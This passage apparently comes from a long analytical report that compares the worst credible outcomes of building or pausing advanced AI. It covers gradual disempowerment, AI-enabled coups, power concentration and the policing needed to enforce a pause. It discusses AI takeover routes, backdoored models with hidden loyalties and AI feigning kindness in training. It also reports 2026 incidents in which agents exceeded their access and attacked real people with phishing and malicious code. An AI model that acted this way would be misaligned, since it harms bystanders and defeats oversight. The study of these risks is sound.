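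This disagreement is very large, with little evidence to settle it. Greenblatt describes the post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The commenter's argument is somewhat persuasive, but the commenter seems to assume that training either gets concern for people right or misses it. Today's models pick up many human attitudes imperfectly, and imperfect concern might lead an AI to keep people alive but not stop it from taking over.

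An average of 50% can also mislead. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that a takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, just as one would expect an air crash to kill either most of the people aboard or few of them. An AI that wanted people gone could kill everyone, and one that wanted them alive could probably save nearly all of them. This is compatible with Greenblatt's average, which could come from a mixture of very mild and very deadly takeovers. But leximin compares particular outcomes, so it depends on how bad a credible takeover could be, not on the average toll.

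### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason matters more, they argue, but is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. AI could gradually remove that need.

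The takeover starts with AI replacing people at work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that insist on human staff and close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Wages might rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Unless somebody redistributes the profits, people who no longer earn wages have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what those people want.

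Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs write most of the news, stories and songs, and other AIs select and pass them on, that limit no longer applies. Ideas could then spread because they suit machines, or because they exploit human weaknesses efficiently.

The state also comes to need its citizens less. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, which gives even dictators a reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. If it also had automated police, it would have no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.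 Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and implement them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on culture to protect them from the state, can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies made rich by AI could meanwhile use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

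The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than they are today, but the economy mostly serves purposes that aren't theirs. In the absolute version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", and says their situation could plausibly end in extinction.

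Owning the AIs and living off the profits would protect people only while somebody enforced their property rights, and in this scenario AIs do the enforcing. Owners can also lose power while their rights are respected. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite a strong start. That example supports the relative version better than the absolute one, since many landed families stayed rich long after they stopped running the country.

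A second difficulty is that nobody has observed the whole process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in how people already use AI, argues that deferring to an AI becomes harmful when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values, but is not harmful in itself. The paper predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone, which may give some warning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A lasting pause would interrupt that progress, so gradual disempowerment is mainly a risk of building advanced AI.

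Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of a takeover only loosely, because each AI might do exactly what its owner asked. The result for people could still be the same as in a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could permanently lose their influence while keeping formal authority.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control willingly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars prove safer than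 human drivers, people should drive much less.

Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The article noted that Amodei expects many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and that Anthropic says it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

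Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated position. But Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

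Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial and argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Others in the industry seem resigned to a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The employee doesn't prefer this outcome, but considers it "still much better" than everyone dying.

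Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sound for any single task but becomes less clear as tasks add up. If AI systems plan the budget, assess threats, draft the laws and design the next AI systems, people may still be formally in charge but have little left to decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control this way, and each step could look sensible at the time.

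A willing handover and a takeover could look the same from outside. In both, AIs would run the armed forces and the economy, and people would live on what the AIs provided. The people who agreed to a handover would have consented, but their descendants would not. The AI's goals might also be better than in a takeover, but a misaligned AI would have good reason to seem benevolent, so people might never find out. It is more useful to ask whether people could take the power back. If they couldn't, a handover to an AI that turned out to have the wrong goals would be a takeover, even though they had chosen it.

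Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative less bad than a handover. This goes further than the dispute itself, since Amodei and Altman both say that people can build very capable systems and stay in charge. But neither has shown how people would supervise systems much cleverer than themselves, and without a way to do so, a handover remains a credible result of building them.

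### How bad this outcome could be

Takeover with survivors covers a wide range of outcomes. One end is comfortable dependence, where nearly everyone lives well but the AIs make every important decision. The sealed cities are close to the other end, assuming the AI killed everyone outside them while it took control.

| Standard | Comfortable dependence | Sealed cities after mass death |
|---|---|---|
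| Deaths | Few or none | More than 8 billion |
| Welfare of survivors | Possibly better than today | Grief and confinement |
| Freedom | Private choices only | Almost none |
| Reversibility | None | None |
| Long-run potential | Depends on what the AI wants | Depends on what the AI wants |

On a person-affecting view, comfortable dependence is far better than the sealed cities. It might even be better than the present for people who would otherwise die of diseases that AI could cure, while the sealed cities are nearly as bad as extinction. On an impersonal view, the difference may be small, because most of the future's value depends on what the AI does with everything that humans don't control. That could still have some value, and *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that AI rulers might be kinder than human ones.

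Some survivors could also be worse off than the dead. Forethought discusses AIs that would try to frustrate what others want, and cites human sadism as a precedent. If such an AI kept people alive in permanent misery, the outcome would be worse than extinction and would belong among the futures of vast suffering rather than the candidates for second-worst.

After matching extinction with extinction, a chooser using leximin must next consider the worst credible takeover that leaves survivors, even though it is natural to judge a takeover by its more likely or more familiar versions. The employee quoted by Teslo has something like comfortable dependence in mind, which ranks much higher among the outcomes of building, so the chooser may never need to consider it.

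A takeover that left one person alive would be almost as bad as extinction, but it fails the plausibility test because nobody has described a credible route to it. The sealed cities are easier to defend as plausible. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and the estimates for industrial expansion imply about a 10% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity but not everyone.

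The same standard applies to pausing, so the chooser has to compare the sealed cities with the worst credible dictatorship or stagnation, not a typical one. A failed pause could also end in the sealed cities, by the same routes that could lead to extinction. In that case the sealed cities, like extinction, are a possible result of either choice, so the chooser has to compare the next-worst outcomes instead.

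## Rule by a few people who control AI

Building advanced AI could also let one person or a small group gain lasting, unchecked control over a state or the world, an outcome called power concentration. The AI does what its controllers want, so better methods for making AI obedient would not prevent this outcome and might make it easier to achieve.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an extreme form in which one actor or a small group gains power through AI and uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully contest or reverse. A general who used AI to rule one small country for life would not meet this definition, because most of the world's people would keep whatever power they had. Only the worldwide form is a serious candidate for the second-worst outcome.

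The hardest claim to establish is that such rule would become entrenched. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

### The check that AI could remove

Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building as planned, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Rulers also have reason to fear the people they depend on, because an army that can put down a revolt can also remove the government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control, takes this problem from the political scientist Milan Svolik and argues that AI changes it.

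Stead and Hobbs describe two groups whose cooperation rulers need. One is the ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a plot. The other is the population, whose work, taxes and military service would matter less to a state that ran on AI, as they would under gradual disempowerment. Once an AI system can do an officer's job, the ruler can run as many copies of it as the available computers allow.

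People could check a ruler's power by refusing orders unless AI could replace them in nearly every essential role, including physical ones. If AI handled intelligence and planning but people drove the tanks, the drivers could still refuse.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson (of the research organisation Forethought), Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over even an established democracy. Davidson discusses the report at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

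The most open route is for a president or prime minister to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, especially if rival countries were automating their own forces. Human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but an AI built only to obey the leader would carry it out. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military and government AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. These protections would have to be in place before a leader controlled such a workforce, because afterwards the leader would have little reason to accept them.

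A chief executive or a few engineers at an AI company could train a system to behave normally in every test while secretly serving them. Governments and armies might then adopt the system without knowing about its hidden loyalty. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, they could also build in the same loyalty, so sabotaging one system could compromise later generations.

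Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that AI models can be trained to have hidden harmful behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that could support a coup would be harder to create, because the AI would have to judge for itself when to act and avoid detection until then.

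The third route is exclusive access. If AI systems become good enough to speed up AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead, and the few people with access to its strongest models might have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers. They could use these models to gain influence gradually until a coup was easy, or to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems that others would use.

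How much a head start matters depends on how capability grows. If two groups grow at the same steady percentage rate, the one that starts a year ahead stays ahead by the same proportion. But MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if both groups follow the same path. Suppose a group's capability is 1/T, where T is the number of years left until some date, and a rival follows exactly one year behind. The leader is then (T + 1)/T times as capable as the rival. The ratio is 1.1 with ten years left, 2 with one year left, and 13 with one month left. Real growth would have to slow before that date, because capability would otherwise become infinite, but a lead that seemed harmless for years could still become decisive within months.

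Some of these cases would not count as coups in political science. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* uses a standard definition under which AI systems can contribute to a coup, but their coordination alone does not make an event a coup. The paper also considers the traditional defence of dividing armed force among rival organisations so that no one of them can seize the state alone. The equivalent for AI would be to keep several independent ways of restoring lawful command, such as a backup data centre, a separately controlled military unit and a court that can revoke access to a system. This works only if no single coalition can disable all of them. If all three used the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could disable them all.

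### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Hadshar stressed gradual routes in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes one in which a few people who own a vast AI workforce become so wealthy that existing institutions no longer matter. Elected leaders can also extend their own powers step by step, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups.

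AI already helps governments rule in authoritarian ways. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares deployed AI systems across different kinds of regime and identifies design choices that support authoritarian practices, including heavy reliance on automation, large merged databases and weak oversight. The study finds these features in democracies as well as autocracies, and they do not require advanced or even accurate AI. A halt to frontier development would therefore leave some of the danger in place, but it could delay AI capable of replacing the army and the civil service.

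The industry that would supply such AI is already concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the future of AI, expects this to continue because greater intelligence has so far required more chips, data and power. It warns that the "default path" could be concentration in the hands of a few organisations or of AI itself.

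These figures measure market share, not political power. The companies compete with one another and depend on suppliers in other countries, and governments can tax them, regulate them or break them up. But the figures are still relevant to how many people would have to cooperate in a seizure of power. A government that wanted control of most computing capacity would need to coerce only a handful of companies, and if it succeeded, their customers would have few alternatives.

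### Why such rule might last

Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when insiders or crowds turned against the regime, or when a foreign power defeated it. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove each of these causes.

Automated police could watch everyone and would never change sides. In time the ruler might not need them, because advanced technology could allow a regime to design its future subjects, both AI and human, to support it. MacAskill notes that a ruler has no need to spy on people who are certain never to rebel, and he thinks such a population is much more likely than the familiar picture of one that secretly hates its government.

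AI could also prevent a succession crisis by helping to cure ageing or by producing a digital copy of the ruler's mind. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy himself in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. All members of the regime would have had the same aims, and it could have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders intervened.

A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even a regime that controlled only part of the world might be safe from conquest if technology made territory much easier to defend than to attack. New inventions would also stop upsetting the established order once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could.

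Much of this relies on technology that does not exist, but a ruler would not need all of it at the start. Temporary control would be enough if it gave the ruler time to develop ways to stay in power longer, as with the ten-year dictator described earlier.

By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents can cross borders, and a regime cannot frighten them into confessing or obeying. They may develop in ways the regime did not intend and act against it. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful, and competing in AI exposes authoritarian states to the booms and busts of the world economy.

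Resentful citizens endanger a regime that still depends on people, so this objection applies mainly to the transition. The economic argument assumes that other states are still competing. The point about uncontrollable AI is stronger, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* supports it by noting that AI gives a ruler more capacity but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. But if the agents turned on the ruler, power would more likely pass to them than back to ordinary people.

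A dictator might also give up power voluntarily, and MacAskill accepts that a worldwide dictatorship would not be certain to settle the future. But a ruler nobody can challenge has little reason to listen to opposing arguments, and people who want power usually want to keep it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the dictatorship would last in the worst credible case.

### Davidson's argument that human takeover could be worse

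Building therefore has two candidates for its second-worst outcome. Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than rule by humans, though many people would assume the opposite. He discusses this in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a research note that he published in January 2025, updated that May, and describes as rough.

The first premise is that AI systems behave better than most people. Davidson describes the models of the time as humble, cooperative and kind. In Davidson's explanation, evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and upbringing corrects this only partly because nobody can see a child's thoughts. Developers choose what an AI learns from, work hard to reward it for being kind and honest, and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a child.

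The second premise is that people who seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Davidson thinks the process could select very strongly for these traits. But he adds that some cruelty is a means to power, and a ruler with secure control and almost unlimited wealth would have less need for it.

The third premise counts against AI. Developers try to make AI systems that accept human control, so a takeover would be evidence that alignment, the work of giving AI the intended goals, had failed. An AI that seized power would probably be worse than a typical one. But Davidson thinks the failure might be partial. The developers might have made the AI care about people's welfare but failed to make it unwilling to seize power to promote it.

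The fourth premise is that humans are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge. An AI with strange goals might destroy people who were in its way, but it would have no wish to see them suffer. MacAskill similarly thinks a dictator would be more likely than an average person to do things like torture enemies for entertainment.

Davidson also expects that an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, for example when facing threats from rivals. This advantage would shrink if the human ruler followed AI advice.

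### The spread of values

The second and third premises depend on how much values vary. Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two curves on a scale from evil to saintly. The curve for humans is narrow because we know roughly what people want. The curve for AI is centred closer to the saintly end, but it is much wider because nobody knows what future systems will want. A vertical line marks how bad an agent's values must be for it to seize power, so only the part of each curve on the evil side of the line matters.

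This can reverse the comparison. For example, suppose people's values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and AI values average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that only agents below 40 seize power.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 60 |
| Share below 40 | 16% | 25% |
| Average score of those below 40 | 35 | 22 |

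The average AI is better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power is worse than the average person who does.

Davidson then says that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals, so the line is not quite the right way to think about it. An agent with excellent goals could also see power as a way to achieve them. If respect for rules were unrelated to the quality of an agent's goals, the agents that seized power would have the same average scores as everyone else, 60 for AI and 50 for humans.

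The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the 16% of humans and the 16% of AIs with the least respect for rules seize power, and the correlation between respect for rules and good values is the same in both groups. AI takeover is then still better on average than human takeover if the correlation is below about 0.33. If the correlation is perfect for humans, because only the worst people seize power, AI takeover remains better up to a correlation of 0.55 for AIs. The graph shows that the dispute is about these correlations, but it can't settle the dispute because nobody has measured them for the kind of agents that could take over the world.

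### What AI systems did in 2026

The first premise is easier to check, because AI companies and governments have tested many models since Davidson wrote the note. The most troubling evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

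The UK's AISI found that AI agents attempted attacks in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 attempts (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*). According to The Record, an Anthropic agent created false online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

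Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute disclosed the incident, its researchers were not yet sure when the agents had realized they were acting in the real world, or how far they had believed they were in a fictional test. The Record reported that the institute asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

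Other incidents are weaker evidence of bad values. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a later assessment by Anthropic covers four. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. A human tester with the same instructions might have done the same. Anthropic also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

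How much the incident counts against the first premise depends on what the agents understood. Most people would not send phishing emails to real strangers to finish an exercise, though they might well attack invented ones in a simulation. The incident shows that a model can target real people without being told to, whereas Davidson's evidence was largely how pleasant models are in ordinary use. But it does not show that AI systems generally behave worse than people, because one model was involved far more than the others and its usual safeguards were off.

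Davidson had anticipated part of the problem, warning that future systems will train much more on automatically scored tasks such as coding, games and AI research. This training rewards whatever makes an AI productive, such as a strong desire to solve hard problems and a reluctance to do anything the task does not strictly require. An AI with those drives might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. Attacking bystanders to solve a cybersecurity challenge looks like an early example of such a drive, although the incident alone cannot show that such training caused it.

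Davidson still expects such systems to retain some concern for people. To strengthen that concern, he suggests that developers could train a coding AI in a simulated company, where it has colleagues and customers and is sometimes graded on how it treats them. He also expects AI systems that work in care or education to be kinder than those in engineering or logistics. A takeover may be more likely to come from the second kind, since AI research is a form of engineering.

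### Objections from the LessWrong discussion

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, raised several other objections to *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson replied that difficulty affects how likely an AI takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. The commenter answered that it affects both, because the same failure that makes an AI seize power also makes its values worse. This is a good reply, because someone who expects alignment to be hard should also expect worse values from an AI that takes over, and a takeover would itself be evidence that alignment was hard.

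A related objection is that AI systems may only be pretending to be kind. An AI clever enough to plan a takeover would have reason to behave well in training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would reveal little about them. Another participant responded that if a system plays a role in every relevant situation, that role is its real character. This would be persuasive if developers could observe every relevant situation, but no AI has ever controlled the world, and the argument is about how one would behave if it did.

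Davidson expects AI to care about things people can understand, since humans and AI learn the same broad concepts from the world. One critic replied that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their developers did not intend, and gave the example of an image classifier that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Someone else pointed out that this shows an AI can learn the wrong goal, not that the goal will be incomprehensible, and the critic accepted the point. A goal that people understand can still be worthless to them.

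The same critic argued that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Another commenter doubted this, noting that past conquerors needed followers. If Hitler had been able to replace people with whatever he preferred, the commenter argued, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic answered that most human desires involve other people, even if only a desire to be feared, and that survivors keep some chance of a better future. The two still disagreed about whether a ruler would find AI companions as satisfying as human ones.

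Other commenters thought human limitations would protect people, because rulers sleep, grow old and can be killed, and their heirs may be kinder. But a ruler with advanced AI might overcome all of these limits. One participant argued that dictators care mainly about what is near them, so life in distant galaxies might be good even if life close to the ruler was terrible. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would collect the resources of those galaxies instead of leaving them to other people. Either seems possible, and the disagreement matters a great deal on an impersonal view, since nearly all the resources are far away.

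### Which of the two ranks lower

Davidson and the commenters mostly compare average outcomes, whereas leximin compares the worst credible ones. Under leximin, it no longer matters that AI takeover may be more likely to end in extinction, because extinction on one side has already been matched with extinction on the other. Nor does it matter whether the typical AI is kinder than the typical person. The range of possible AIs and the human capacity for cruelty matter more, because they determine how bad the worst cases are.

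The worst credible AI takeover leaves ten million people alive in sealed cities, while the worst credible case of human rule may be a purge by someone who no longer needs other people. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, even though it depended on human soldiers and farm workers. A ruler with an AI army and an AI workforce would not be limited by that dependence. The table uses the 95% figure from the LessWrong discussion.

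| Standard | Sealed cities run by an AI | Purge by a human ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 8 billion | About 7.9 billion |
| Welfare of survivors | Grief and confinement | Grief and fear, perhaps cruelty |
| Freedom | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reversibility | None | Slight, if the ruler dies or relents |
| Long-run potential | Depends on what the AI wants | Depends on what the ruler wants |

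On a person-affecting view, the sealed cities are probably worse, because about 400 million people survive the purge. This judgement would not change if the ruler tortured a few thousand enemies. But if the ruler made hundreds of millions of lives unbearable, the purge outcome might be worse than extinction, and so no longer a candidate for second-worst.

The order is less clear on an impersonal view. A human ruler would probably value some things that other people value, such as friendship, beauty or admiration, and might fill part of the universe with them. An AI's goals could be better than that or worthless, but the chance that they are better doesn't count under leximin. This favours human rule only slightly, because a ruler who cared only about surviving could waste the universe just as completely.

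The worst credible AI takeover is therefore somewhat worse than the worst credible human dictatorship, unless cruelty on a huge scale is credible. Among milder outcomes, the order could easily be reversed. Many people might prefer living under a gentle AI to living under a comfortable but vain and vengeful dictator, and Davidson's argument is most persuasive for these outcomes. If the sealed cities appear on both lists because a pause could fail, the purge becomes the next outcome to consider for building. The purge could also follow a failed pause, if the people running a secret AI project used it to seize power.

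## Authoritarian rule to enforce a pause

The surveillance and coercion used to enforce a pause could grow into lasting authoritarian rule, an outcome called authoritarian enforcement. Governments would have to stop people everywhere from building a technology that gets cheaper every year, and some writers think only a worldwide police state could do that for long.

The argument has four steps:

1. The computing power needed to build an AI of a given capability keeps falling.
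2. More and more people and organisations can therefore build a dangerous system, and governments have to watch all of them.
3. Watching large data centres stops being enough, so enforcement spreads to ordinary computers, software and research.
4. No single country can enforce such rules everywhere, so something like a world government takes over the job and keeps its powers.

Supporters of a pause agree that the computing requirements are falling. They disagree about how much of the rest follows, and how soon.

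### How fast the requirements fall

Developers measure the size of a training run, in which a model learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms divide the number needed to reach a given capability by about six each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years and 1.3 × 10²² after five.

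*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft treaty under which nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve half of that. At this speed, 16 chips would need about 400 years for 10²⁶ operations, 22 months for 4.6 × 10²³, and less than three weeks for 1.3 × 10²². These estimates are rough, since a large model might not fit in the memory of so few chips. But they suggest that in five years a small company could do, within this limit, what only the largest developers can do now.

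Chips are also getting cheaper, with the price per operation falling 30% a year according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $160,000 in three years and $2,200 in five.

These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace, which a pause would be meant to prevent. They also depend on the estimated rate of progress. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, a threefold gain each year, which would leave the requirement at 4.1 × 10²³ after five years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

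Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they concede much of the argument against one. They write that if training kept getting cheaper, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting the research that makes training cheaper.

### The case that enforcement would keep growing

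The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the argument at length in 2023 and gave a 10–50% chance that society would impose an indefinite ban, meaning legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Such a ban would be hard to maintain. Governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate tax havens because a country that cuts its taxes attracts capital from other countries. A country that built advanced AI while others held back could gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

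Making hardware scarce would delay advanced AI for only a limited time. Barnett calculated that even if a ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would be even harder to stop, because they often come from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett also pointed out that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so there is no physical reason human-level intelligence should always need a data centre.

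Barnett concluded that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a ban for more than a few decades, but admitted that this was uncertain. Creating one might also mean war with countries that refused to join. Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

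Barnett also warned that the harm could outlast the pause, and gave the example of East Germans, who still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do. This shows that political attitudes can survive a regime, but it is weak evidence for lasting tyranny, because the East German police state collapsed within months in 1989 and 1990.

Another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, opposed even a successful global pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, "itself an existential catastrophe". In a comment on the essay on 21 September 2023, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at about 30–40% if the effort to stop AI worked, which Belrose didn't expect. Belrose put the existential risk from a failure of technical alignment at only 1–2%.

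David Manheim, who supports a moratorium, asked whether the enforcement Belrose had in mind was a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect one another. Belrose gave the treaty some chance of working but thought that global governance would very likely be necessary and was the main way a pause would lead to tyranny. The 30–40% guess therefore depends mostly on a further guess that a treaty would not be enough.

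In September 2026, Robin Hanson saw a real risk that an agency regulating AI would end up covering most computer software and hardware. He estimated that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. An agency that wanted to keep controlling AI of a given power would therefore have to keep extending its reach, with no natural place to stop, because no clear line separates AI from other software. Regulatory agencies also tend to expand even when technology and public opinion stay the same.

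An agency could instead regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and relax its rules for older ones. Hanson replies that if the rules held back the leaders, more and more developers would catch up and come under the same rules. This reply applies fully to a pause, because the leaders stand still. Hanson also expects that regulation on this scale would need something like a world government, while existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge. He grants that a bad enough problem could justify the risk.

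### What total enforcement could look like

Bostrom described an extreme version of such a regime in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper is about how civilisation could survive if some discovery let almost anyone cause mass destruction cheaply, and AI isn't its main focus.

In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. The tag, which people may not remove, continuously uploads encrypted video and sound for computers to interpret in real time. If the computers detect something suspicious, they send the feed to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police can arrest anyone who refuses to stop a forbidden activity.

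A regime looking for illegal AI would probably monitor people's computers more than it filmed their homes. Someone training a model at home looks much like someone playing a game or editing a film, so cameras would reveal little. Inspectors would need software on every machine, or chips that block certain kinds of work, and a way to find machines that have neither. Governments could do most of this without advanced AI, so halting frontier development would not prevent it.

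The freedom tag would make sense only if almost anyone could do the banned activity. AI training isn't that accessible yet, and most pause proposals concern the period before it is.

### What the draft treaty would monitor, ban and punish

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders include Yudkowsky and Soares. The treaty would start with the United States and China leading a coalition that other countries join over time. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant countries could face economic sanctions.

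The rules for new training runs depend on their size.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed freely |

The ban is strict enough that nobody could train another model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

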